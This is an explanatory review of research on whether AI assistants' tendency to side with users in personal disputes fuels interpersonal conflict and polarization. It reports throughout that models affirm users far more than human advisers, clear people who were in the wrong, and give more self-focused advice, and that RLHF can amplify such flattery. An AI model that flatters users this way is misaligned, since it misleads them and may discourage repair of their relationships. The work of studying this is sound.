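# Population-level effects of AI affirmation on social conflict and polarization

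## The claim and the terms it rests on

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They often agree with the user, and when the user is complaining about someone else, agreeing means taking the user's side. More than a billion people use such assistants. If many of them hear that they are right in their quarrels, the combined effect could in principle change how much conflict a society has, or how bitter that conflict gets.

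Two hypothetical flatmates, Dana and Lee, have stopped speaking. Lee had a friend to stay for nine nights without asking, and Dana changed the wifi password and refused to give Lee the new one until the friend had gone. Each of them describes the dispute to an AI assistant. Dana dwells on the nine nights and mentions the password in passing, while Lee dwells on the password and says the friend stayed "a few" nights. Dana's assistant replies that she has every reason to be annoyed and that changing the password was a fair way to set a boundary. Lee's assistant replies that there is nothing wrong with having a friend over and that Dana owes him an apology.

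### What the words mean

Both replies are affirmation, meaning that they tell users their action, view or feeling is right or justified, whether or not it is. Sycophancy is affirmation beyond what the facts or a fair outside judge would support. A neighbour who had heard both stories might say that Dana had good reason to be annoyed about the guest but was wrong to cut off the wifi. By that standard, the reply about her annoyance was only affirmation, while the reply about the password was also sycophantic. Each assistant heard only one side, so its reply could fit the user's account perfectly and still be sycophantic.

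Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues used Reddit readers' judgments to identify sycophantic AI replies, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. On one Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they are at fault. Cheng's team picked out posts by people whom most readers thought were in the wrong, such as someone who had left trash in a park that had no trash cans. An AI reply that endorsed such a person counted as sycophantic.

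Much of the research uses "sycophancy" more loosely. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) list four things that earlier work had measured as sycophancy: agreeing with false statements, endorsing what users did in a personal conflict, backing their political views, and not challenging how they framed a question. In their own experiments, a "sycophantic" AI is one that actively affirms users, whether or not they deserve it, so the results are about affirmation in general.

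Dana and Lee each brought a grievance to the chat, meaning a belief that another person or group has wronged them. Such a belief can be true, false or, as here, partly true. Their quarrel over the wifi is an interpersonal conflict, a dispute between people who know or deal with each other, such as partners, colleagues or neighbours. Intergroup conflict is hostility between people as members of groups, such as parties, religions or ethnic groups. Either can easily exist without the other. A man who despises the opposing party may still lend his ladder to a neighbour who votes for it, and Dana and Lee may not be speaking even though they vote the same way. But an interpersonal conflict can turn into an intergroup one, for example if Dana begins telling her friends that Lee's behaviour is typical of people who share his religion or politics.

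Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on policies or facts. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, and pollsters usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In a hypothetical town, two parties argue about rent control. On a scale from 0 to 10, supporters of one party average 6 and supporters of the other average 4, and each side rates the other at 20 degrees on the thermometer. Five years later the averages are 8 and 2, and each side rates the other at 45 degrees. Issue polarization has tripled, from 2 points to 6, while affective polarization has fallen. Affective polarization could also rise on its own, if the thermometer ratings dropped to 5 degrees while opinions on rent stayed the same. An assistant that praised everyone's arguments about rent might increase only issue polarization,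 while one that agreed with users that their opponents are crooks might increase only affective polarization.

### Four premises

The claim that AI affirmation worsens conflict across a society breaks down into four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Assistants affirm grievances more than the user's other confidants would.
2. Affirmation changes what users believe, feel or do.
3. These changes persist and add up.
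4. The result is more conflict, or worse conflict, than in the comparison case, meaning whatever the user would have had instead of the affirming AI.

Evidence for the first of these comes from Cheng's study, in which AI models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, according to Scientific American. AI affirmation may also differ in kind from human flattery. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts human flatterers, who have a goal and usually a place in some hierarchy, with AI models, whose agreeableness is a statistical tendency that applies across all topics and users. Dana's best friend will take Dana's side, but one assistant can side with both Dana and Lee.

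*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the preprint of Cheng's study, proposes that when an AI affirms what users did, they may come to see the dispute differently and make less effort to repair it. Participants who got affirming replies were less likely to say that they should apologize. In a separate test with 1,099 people, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants blamed the other person no more after a single conversation with an affirming AI than after one with a neutral AI. The two findings are compatible, since Dana might think no worse of Lee than before and still not knock on his door.

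The effect must also last. Dana may have calmed down by morning, and if she hasn't, a mutual friend may change her mind. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and family can supply the pushback that an affirming AI leaves out. They worry that repeated affirmation will gradually change those relationships and so weaken that pushback.

A population-level effect is a change in the average, spread or rate of some outcome across a society, as opposed to a change in one user. Even lasting changes in individual users can cancel out in the average. If AI replies push a million people toward conflict and another million toward making peace, the average level of conflict may stay the same, though the spread will have grown.

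### How many people take their troubles to AI

About half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support, as do one in five adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026, a chart from the same survey).

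A poll from May 2026 comes closer to measuring how many people take quarrels to AI. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of US adults who use the internet had turned to AI in the previous six months for a social, emotional or personal purpose. Those purposes included amusing oneself, which 66% of the group had done. More usefully, the tables behind the poll (Rainie and Husser, 2026) show that 38% of the group, or about 10% of adult internet users, had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices. Republicans in the group had done this about as often as Democrats (40% and 37%).

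Other questions in the poll were explicitly about difficulties with other people. Of the same group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with others, 29% had talked to it about problems in their personal relationships, and 26% about problems in their work relationships. This means that between 7% and 14% of American adult internet users, depending on the wording of the question, bring an AI their difficulties with other people. Only 11% of the group had used AI to explore who or what to vote for. In addition, 55% said that AI validates their feelings, and 35% said that it at times agrees with them too much, which roughly corresponds to the distinction between affirmation and sycophancy as users perceive it.

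British figures are higher. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released in October 2026, 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, including 42% of Generation Z. Of the respondents who use chatbots this way, 54% found AI more helpful than their family and friends, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that 31% of regular users turn to AI for personal and emotional support, but a share of regular users is weaker evidence about the public at large.

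Young people are well ahead of everyone else in using AI, and young Americans may not be typical. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 68% had asked AI for some kind of advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Only about 20% of those in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

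None of these surveys counted grievances specifically. Someone who asks for help with a shy nephew, for example, has a difficulty involving another person but no complaint against him.

### Compared with what

Whether the assistant's affirming reply made Dana's quarrel worse depends on what she would have done without it. She might have told nobody, and either slept on it or lain awake rehearsing speeches. She might have phoned a frank friend, who would have stopped her at the words "so I changed the password". Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, values this sort of reaction. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American. Or Dana might have opened a social media feed and found strangers trading stories about nightmare flatmates and urging each other to put the offender's things out on the street. Compared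 with the friend's response, the assistant's reply makes the quarrel worse, but it may well be calmer than anything she would have read in the feed.

Some friends are not frank either. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how much various kinds of support would matter to them, from someone close or from an AI. Participants wanted emotional support from people far more than from AI, by 0.77 standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally considered small). For "esteem support", which includes validation, the difference was 0.64. These ratings measure what people want, which their friends may not provide. Still, someone seeking validation probably chooses a friend who seems likely to give it. If that friend would have done so, turning to an AI instead replaces one source of affirmation with another.

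Experimenters face the same choice when they pick a control group. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to an affirming AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with the affirming AI felt more certain of their perspectives than those with the challenging AI, but did not differ significantly from those with the neutral AI. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that an affirming AI makes people more certain than a neutral one does. The first of Cheng's experiments, as Scientific American describes it, used a polite but critical AI for comparison, so part of the difference it found could come from criticism making people more willing to apologize.

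What AI displaces seems to vary a great deal from person to person. One respondent in the Elon University poll wrote about recurring arguments with a boyfriend, "I never vent to my friends about this". For that respondent the alternative to AI is silence, and 39% of the poll's group had told AI things they would not tell other people. For others, AI competes with friends and relatives. *사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* (김, 2026), a Korean news story whose headline begins "I like you better than people", reported a job site's survey of 1,110 Generation Z job seekers. Asked whom they turn to first with a worry, 31% named a friend, 26% AI, 18% family and 13% a partner. Job seekers on one website don't represent Korea as a whole, but some of them clearly turn to AI before people who might have objected. Scrolling is another realistic alternative to AI. Gault reported that six in ten of the young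 people in Gallup's survey often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely.

Judging the effect on a whole society would require weighing these cases by how common they are, which nobody has yet measured. It would also require distinguishing more conflict from worse conflict, because conflict can increase without getting worse. Suppose Lee had also owed Dana four months' rent and she had been too timid to mention it. An assistant that told her she was in the right would have started an overdue argument. The same is largely true of justified grievances against employers or landlords, and of politics, where two parties that move further apart on rent control may give voters a clearer choice than they had before.

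## How often AI systems take the user's side

The main evidence that AI models affirm people more than other people do is the study by Myra Cheng's team, which *Science* published in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In 2025 the team tested 11 models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three collections of text:

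- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a human, usually a top-rated Reddit comment and occasionally a professional columnist's reply
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they are at fault, all by authors whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements, drawn from a Reddit advice forum, in which people mention doing or planning something harmful, such as pretending to have posted documents that they never sent

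For the advice requests and the harmful statements, the team had GPT-4o sort every reply into one of four groups: explicit approval of what the user did, explicit disapproval, implicit approval (for example, answering the question without commenting on the behaviour) and neutral. The "action endorsement rate" is the percentage of explicit approvals among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved. If Dana asked about the wifi password ten times and got three replies that explicitly approved, one that explicitly disapproved and six that only suggested ways to start a conversation with Lee, the rate would be 75%. The team left out the implicit and neutral replies because people could not reliably tell them apart. Two human annotators agreed on 49% of replies when they used all four groups, but on 84% when they only had to separate approval from disapproval.

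The headline result, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, refers to a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, the human answers had an endorsement rate of 39%, while the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, according to the counts in the preprint. The gap is therefore about 48 percentage points (the published paper gives both 48 and 49), and the models' rate is more than double the human one. The paper's chart also labels each model with its distance from the human 39%. Reading the 49% as a relative increase would wrongly put the models' rate at about 58%.

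The same counts show where the gap comes from. The table covers the human answers and six of the models, and its first three columns give percentages of all replies.

| Who replied | Approved | Disapproved | No explicit stance | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% | 80% |
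| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 58% | 94% |

Most replies, from both humans and models, took no explicit stance. Humans disapproved in about 20% of their replies, while no model disapproved in more than 7%. Mistral-7B approved slightly less often than the humans but still has an endorsement rate of 77%, because it almost never disapproved. Much of the difference the study measured therefore comes from models criticizing less rather than praising more. This distinction may matter little to Dana, since either way nobody tells her that she should have left the password alone.

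When the models had to give only a verdict on the Reddit posts, they cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. When they could answer freely, the average was 56%. The human baseline is 0%, but only because the team chose posts where the forum had condemned the poster. Any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum would score above zero, probably including most individual Reddit users.

On the harmful statements, the average endorsement rate was 47%, ranging from 22% for a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. There is no human baseline, and the rate again covers only the replies that took a stance. GPT-5 took a stance in just 8% of its replies, so its rate of 57% means that it explicitly approved of only about 4% of the statements. That would still be a lot of bad advice at the scale on which people use these systems.

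### Both sides of the same quarrel

A model that clears many people whom Reddit condemned may be lenient towards everyone rather than siding with the user. Telling the two apart requires both parties' accounts of the same conflict. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,591 pairs of stories. Each pair consisted of a Reddit post whose author the forum had cleared and a version of the same events from the opponent's perspective. In 25% of the pairs, the model, given no special instructions, told both narrators that they were not at fault.

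At that rate, about one time in four the model would tell both people in a quarrel like Dana and Lee's that they were in the right. Some of those answers may be correct, because in some quarrels neither person is at fault. In the other three quarters of cases, the model blamed at least one narrator, so it did not side with the speaker automatically. It sided with both people in 19% of pairs when Naveed and Fain told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and in 63% when they told it to put agreement and validation first.

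### Are Reddit users a fair yardstick?

People who answer strangers on Reddit have little to lose by being blunt. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum's verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population, and they report that their result holds when online crowdworkers do the judging instead. But those workers are strangers too. Unlike a stranger, Dana's friend has to maintain the friendship, which is a reason to agree with her.

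Hearing only one side can't be the whole reason that friends and AI models agree with the person telling the story, because Reddit readers condemned these posters after reading only the posters' own accounts of what they had done.

Neither Cheng's team nor Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often friends take the speaker's side, but the three-week trial by Ibrahim's team offers an indirect hint. Participants who talked to an affirming AI felt slightly less understood by it than by the people in their lives, by 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 points for a neutral AI. Feeling understood is not the same as hearing that one is right, but if friends were anywhere near as critical as Reddit, the affirming AI should probably have scored higher than the people in participants' lives. The first premise is therefore well supported when AI is compared with strangers, but untested when it is compared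 with friends, where the gap is probably much smaller than 48 points.

### How training produces affirmation

Developers first train an AI model to predict enormous amounts of text (pretraining), then turn it into an assistant (post-training), partly by rewarding the kinds of replies that people rate highly. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that each phase contributes to sycophancy in a different way, although researchers usually blame the ratings. They gave multiple-choice questions of fact to 13 versions of small open models, taken from successive stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted towards whatever answer the prompt claimed was right, and they shifted further if the claim came from a professor than if it came from someone unreliable. Once they had answered, they mostly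 kept their answer when the user objected, whereas every post-trained version gave way more often.

This finding about multiple-choice questions may not carry over to quarrels. If it does, Dana's remark that she was right to change the password would sway even a model trained without human ratings, while the tendency to back down when she protests would come from post-training.

Learning from ratings usually works like this:

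1. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. From many such choices, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to give high scores to the sort of reply that people pick.
3. They then adjust the assistant so that it produces more replies with high scores.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), if people pick affirming replies even slightly more often than others, the reward model will tend to score affirmation slightly higher, and the last training step can turn that slight advantage into a strong tendency to affirm. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that whether affirmation increases or decreases depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's belief and getting a high score, across the replies the model gave before this training. To a first approximation,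 affirmation increases if the endorsing replies score higher on average than the rest.

A made-up example shows how large the amplification can be. Suppose that half of a model's replies to Dana affirm her, and that raters prefer an affirming reply to a non-affirming one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning choices into scores, this preference gives a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If nothing else about the replies affects their scores, training multiplies the odds of an affirming reply by e^(0.2k), where k is how strongly the developer optimizes for the score. With k = 10, the odds go from 1:1 to about 7:1, and 88% of the replies now affirm Dana, even though the raters were nearly indifferent. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that developers could use to prevent any increase.

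Real preferences do seem to be about that weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI replies. They measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a set Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. Much of the preference concerned claims that deserved agreement. The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple story in which human ratings teach models to flatter.

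The paper's figures for quarrels are less reassuring. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's volunteers favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, the largest gap for any kind of claim in its main comparison. The crowdworkers favoured it by only 3.4 points, and the people in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. So how much affirmation a model learns in the situations that matter here may depend a great deal on whose ratings its developer uses. Chatbot Arena's volunteers resemble ordinary users more than the other two groups do, because they write their own messages and choose the reply they like best.

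Developers can also have another AI model do the rating, following written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that played down those values. They had searched for values likely to have this effect, but randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

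The best-known case of excessive affirmation in a released product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Cheng's team measured GPT-4o's 91% endorsement rate on the advice requests using a version from November 2024, which had caused no similar outcry.

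### What memory adds

AI assistants increasingly draw on information about their users, from either a stored profile or earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from fictional users that invited sycophantic agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversations that revealed a personality also raised it, even when they came from a different fictional user, whereas a long stretch of impersonal text lowered it slightly. Models seem to agree more when they are given personal information, even if it isn't about the current user.

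Two other studies report similar results. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in every model. Profiles had no such effect on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, possibly because it compiled them poorly. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, finds that models use more deferential and agreeing language with memory on than with it off. None of this research was specifically about grievances, but a user who complains about the same flatmate every week gives an assistant with memory a long record of one side of the story.

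### How newer models compare

Cheng's team finished testing in August 2025, and most of the models it used are now out of date. The broadest newer comparison is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). As part of a larger experiment on economic decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann took 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or choosing investments, and wrote two opening messages for each, one for each way a user might lean. They sent all 60 messages to the models in their experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Then they had an AI model count the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

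All 102 models gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models did so somewhat less than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024, with an estimated change of −0.24 percentage points a year. Ratings of how much the models agreed with users and flattered them showed no significant trend either. The comparison is weakened because the researchers had to switch to a different AI rater for models added after April 2026, and because they assigned a neutral score to the 27% of cases in which the rater found no arguments on either side. More importantly, someone deciding how much money to give a stranger has no opponent or grievance, so a model could be even-handed about investments and still take the user's side in a dispute with another person.

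The 2026 evidence on quarrels is more limited, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. Naveed and Fain also gave GPT-5.4-mini, the model that cleared both sides in a quarter of conflicts, more than 8,000 other prompts. Most were requests for advice, Reddit posts by people in the wrong, or statements with questionable assumptions. The model validated the user in 78% of its replies and accepted the user's framing in half. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 analysis of real conversations with Claude found that sycophantic replies were most common in relationship advice.

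### Will competition increase affirmation?

If people like being affirmed, companies that compete for users may supply more of it. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy. In their experiments, participants rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. After an affirming conversation, they also trusted the AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They didn't seem to notice the slant. In the preprint's analysis of their written comments, 7% of those who had the affirming AI called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had the critical one.

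However, the critical AI in Cheng's live-chat experiment had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so preferring another AI to it doesn't show that people want unlimited praise. In a milder comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which one they would most like to continue with. The affirming AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen AI gave the most useful advice.

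Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot designed to be about as sycophantic as ChatGPT with one instructed to be more sycophantic. In the first, 62% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% in the second. Users found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if user preferences were driving a race towards ever more flattery. Users preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points, so newer models seem to appeal to people for reasons other than greater sycophancy.

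These findings appear to conflict because the studies used different comparisons. Cheng's participants compared affirmation with condemnation. Ibrahim's neutral AI was also less affirming than an ordinary assistant, because the researchers used a second AI step to remove any validating language that GPT-4o produced by default. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a roughly ordinary level of affirmation with higher levels. Naveed and Fain tested versions both less and more affirming than the default model, with 200 people who discussed policy questions. People rated a version that put accuracy first lower than the default by 0.78 points on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust, all on five-point scales. They rated versions with extra sycophancy no higher than the default.

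The simplest interpretation is that users' approval rises with affirmation up to about the level that companies now supply, then levels off or dips. The April 2025 update fits this interpretation, since it exceeded that level and users objected. If this is right, competition will not drive affirmation much higher, but it will not reduce it either, because users would probably be less satisfied with a noticeably franker assistant and trust it less. Affirmation would then stay roughly flat, as it has since 2024.

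But the evidence for a ceiling comes from economic tasks and policy discussions, and someone who is furious with a flatmate may want more support than someone choosing investments. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison also would not detect an increase that came from memory, because their 60 opening messages contained no information about the writer, whereas Dana may already have told the assistant a great deal about Lee.

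## What an agreeing AI does to a personal quarrel

Affirmation matters for conflict only if it changes how people see a dispute or what they do about it. Dana may enjoy hearing that she was right to change the wifi password and still knock on Lee's door that evening to make peace. Cheng's team tested whether affirmation has such effects in three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, according to The Decoder. Ibrahim and colleagues later ran their own experiments, including one that lasted three weeks, and compared affirmation with a milder alternative than Cheng's team had used.

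### Cheng's three experiments

Two of the experiments used written stories. The preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* describes one of them in detail. In that experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed all four posters, while GPT-4o had cleared them. In one post, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house at Christmas, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage.

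Participants imagined they were the poster and read an AI reply that told them either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't. They wrote a message to the other person in the story, then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated three statements: that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Cheng's team combined these three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The other story experiment, which appears only in the published paper, also tested whether knowing that the reply came from an AI made a difference.

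In the remaining experiment, 800 people discussed a real dispute of their own with an AI in a live chat of eight rounds. The team had recruited 1,713 people and kept those who remembered a dispute "very similar" to one of four examples, such as visiting an ex's art show without telling one's partner, or leaving a sibling out of a party. The AI had instructions to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, participants answered the same rating questions as the people who had read stories.

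In all three experiments, people who got affirming replies felt more in the right and less willing to repair the conflict than people who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Stories, with a test of AI labelling | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

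These percentages are differences between average ratings, so the last row does not mean that 10% fewer people would apologize. In the live chat, people with the affirming AI rated themselves at about 5.1 for being in the right, compared with 4.1 for those with the critical AI. Their willingness to repair averaged about 4.2, compared with 4.7. The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. If it ran from 0 to 6, the same one-point difference in feeling right would be an increase of about a third. Standard deviations avoid this problem. The preprint's margins of error imply a difference of about 0.6 SD in feeling right, which is medium-sized by the usual convention, and about 0.25 SD in willingness to repair, which is small.

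The live-chat results are the best guide to what happens outside the laboratory. Participants who read a stranger's story had no memory of the event and no relationship at stake, and the AI's verdict may have been the only opinion about it that they had heard. Their ratings may partly show that they understood the reply. They had also just written a message explaining why they were in the right or in the wrong, which may have persuaded them further of the verdict. People in the live chat knew what had happened, usually had a view of it already, and could argue with the AI. The affirming AI was also fairly realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often when given the same conversations.

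### Why tone and labels made no difference

Making the AI replies friendlier had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Cheng's team had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to the stories in the voice of a close friend, with openings such as "Hey there", while keeping the verdicts and reasons the same. The Decoder reports that telling participants that a reply came from an AI made no difference either.

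The most likely explanation is that people responded to the verdict. If Dana hears that cutting off the wifi was fair, it matters little whether the message is chatty or dry. Developers would therefore probably not weaken the effect by making their assistants sound colder or by reminding users that they are talking to a machine, if the verdicts stayed the same.

Participants' beliefs about the adviser may still have mattered. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Cheng's team as saying that affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who saw the AI as more objective. But the influence could run the other way, since someone who has just accepted a flattering verdict has a good reason to call its source objective.

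The live chats suggest another explanation for the drop in willingness to repair. The affirming AI mentioned the other person less often than the critical one did, and it raised that person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies. Dana could chat for eight rounds without hearing why Lee might be angry. The researchers describe this finding as exploratory. The effect of leaving Lee out is also hard to separate from the effect of the AI's verdict, because an AI can hardly argue that Dana was unfair to Lee without mentioning Lee.

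### What the live chat did not measure

Every participant in the live chat talked to either an affirming or a critical AI, and nobody rated the dispute beforehand, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from affirmation. Perhaps people started at 4.6 on the scale for feeling right, and each AI moved them by half a point in opposite directions. Or perhaps they started at 5.1, the affirming AI changed nothing, and the critical AI lowered their rating by a full point. In that case, talking to her assistant would not have changed how sure Dana was that she was right. She would have missed a chance to change her mind only if she would otherwise have talked to a frank friend.

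The measure of repair also doesn't show whether participants would actually apologize. All three statements are about what participants "should" do, and people often fail to do what they think they should. The disputes were in the past, and some were probably over. Nobody checked whether participants later contacted the other person.

Unlike ordinary assistants, both experimental AIs had instructions not to suggest any action or message unless the user asked about one. An assistant without that restriction might tell Dana she was right and then offer to help her write to Lee. A friendly note could help their relationship more than the verdict harmed it, but the assistant could equally offer to write a cold one.

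No one established who was at fault, either. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts in which either person might have a case, so some participants who were told they were right presumably were. By the definitions used here, only some of the AI's affirmation was sycophantic. A person loses nothing by deciding against an unnecessary apology, while a critical AI does some harm if it persuades a blameless person to apologize. The 10% difference combines deserved and undeserved apologies.

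Finally, in all four examples the participant is accused of upsetting someone, such as a partner hurt about the art show or a sibling hurt about the party. This fits Dana's position on the password, but not her complaint about the nine nights. Someone with a grievance normally wonders whether to confront the other person, demand an apology, complain to a third party or end the relationship, and Cheng's experiments did not cover any of these. The results are therefore evidence about whether people admit their own faults, which helps to end conflicts, and are much weaker evidence about what might start or escalate them.

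### Three weeks with an affirming AI

Ibrahim and colleagues compared affirmation with neutral replies, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. This isolates the effect of affirmation better than Cheng's comparison does. They were mainly interested in how people feel about those closest to them, which they studied in stages.

A survey asked people what support they want from others and from AI. In a follow-up study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either an affirming or a neutral AI. People rated the affirming AI 0.54 SD higher than the neutral one for emotional support and 0.73 SD higher for esteem support, the two kinds that survey respondents had mainly wanted from friends and family. They did not rate it significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives.

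In a further experiment, 592 people each named someone they would normally go to for advice, talked to one of the AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After an affirming chat, people expected it to take slightly more effort to make the person understand them (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were somewhat larger when the person was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

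If Dana reacts like this, she may decide not to call the friend who would have asked about the password. Affirmation could then prolong the quarrel without changing her opinion of it, by keeping her from someone who might have changed her mind. But the participants only made predictions. Feeling that one has talked enough could also be good if the alternative is another evening of complaining.

In the three-week trial, participants in the AI groups were asked to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had designed around actions that might be unwise. Some involved other people, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, while others concerned only the user, such as neglecting sleep. The AI kept no memory of earlier chats. About 84% of these participants completed all 12 conversations.

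By the end, those with the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral AI, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 (a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent no less time with other people. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did.

The researchers attribute the drop in satisfaction to people comparing their friends and relatives with the AI. The affirming AI made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and relatives did, and in a statistical analysis this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the effect. Participants did not rate the people in their lives as any worse at understanding them. Dana's friends would not have changed either, but she would be comparing them with a more agreeable AI.

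This result is tentative. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as one of many exploratory outcomes, and the difference was a fifth of a point. They measured satisfaction in weekly surveys, but the group without AI took only the study's first and last surveys. So the trial shows lower satisfaction relative to a neutral AI, but it doesn't show whether three weeks of affirmation left people less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

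The finding also isn't about conflict, since someone who finds their friends a little less satisfying might become more impatient with them or might hardly notice. The trial's other results give little sign that people became harder to get on with. Users of the affirming AI showed no loss of intellectual humility (willingness to accept that one may be mistaken) and did not rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person. They tended slightly to rate themselves above the specific people in their lives (0.11 SD), but this was not statistically significant.

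The most worrying result for quarrels is that participants said they were more likely to act on the affirming AI's advice than on advice from the others, and a separate analysis found its advice more self-focused and less considerate of other people. An assistant that gives worse advice and is more persuasive could do harm even if it didn't change its users' opinion of anyone else.

### Why blame did not rise

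People who complain to an affirming AI might come away thinking worse of the person they complained about, which would explain the lower satisfaction more directly. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this separately with 1,099 people and found that one conversation with the affirming AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than a conversation with a neutral AI did.

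This seems at first to conflict with Cheng's live chat, where one conversation shifted people's view of their own conduct by a full point. Sample size probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. If half the participants talked to each AI, the study had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.17 SD, well below the 0.6 SD that Cheng's team found for feeling in the right. It could easily have missed a difference smaller than 0.17 SD.

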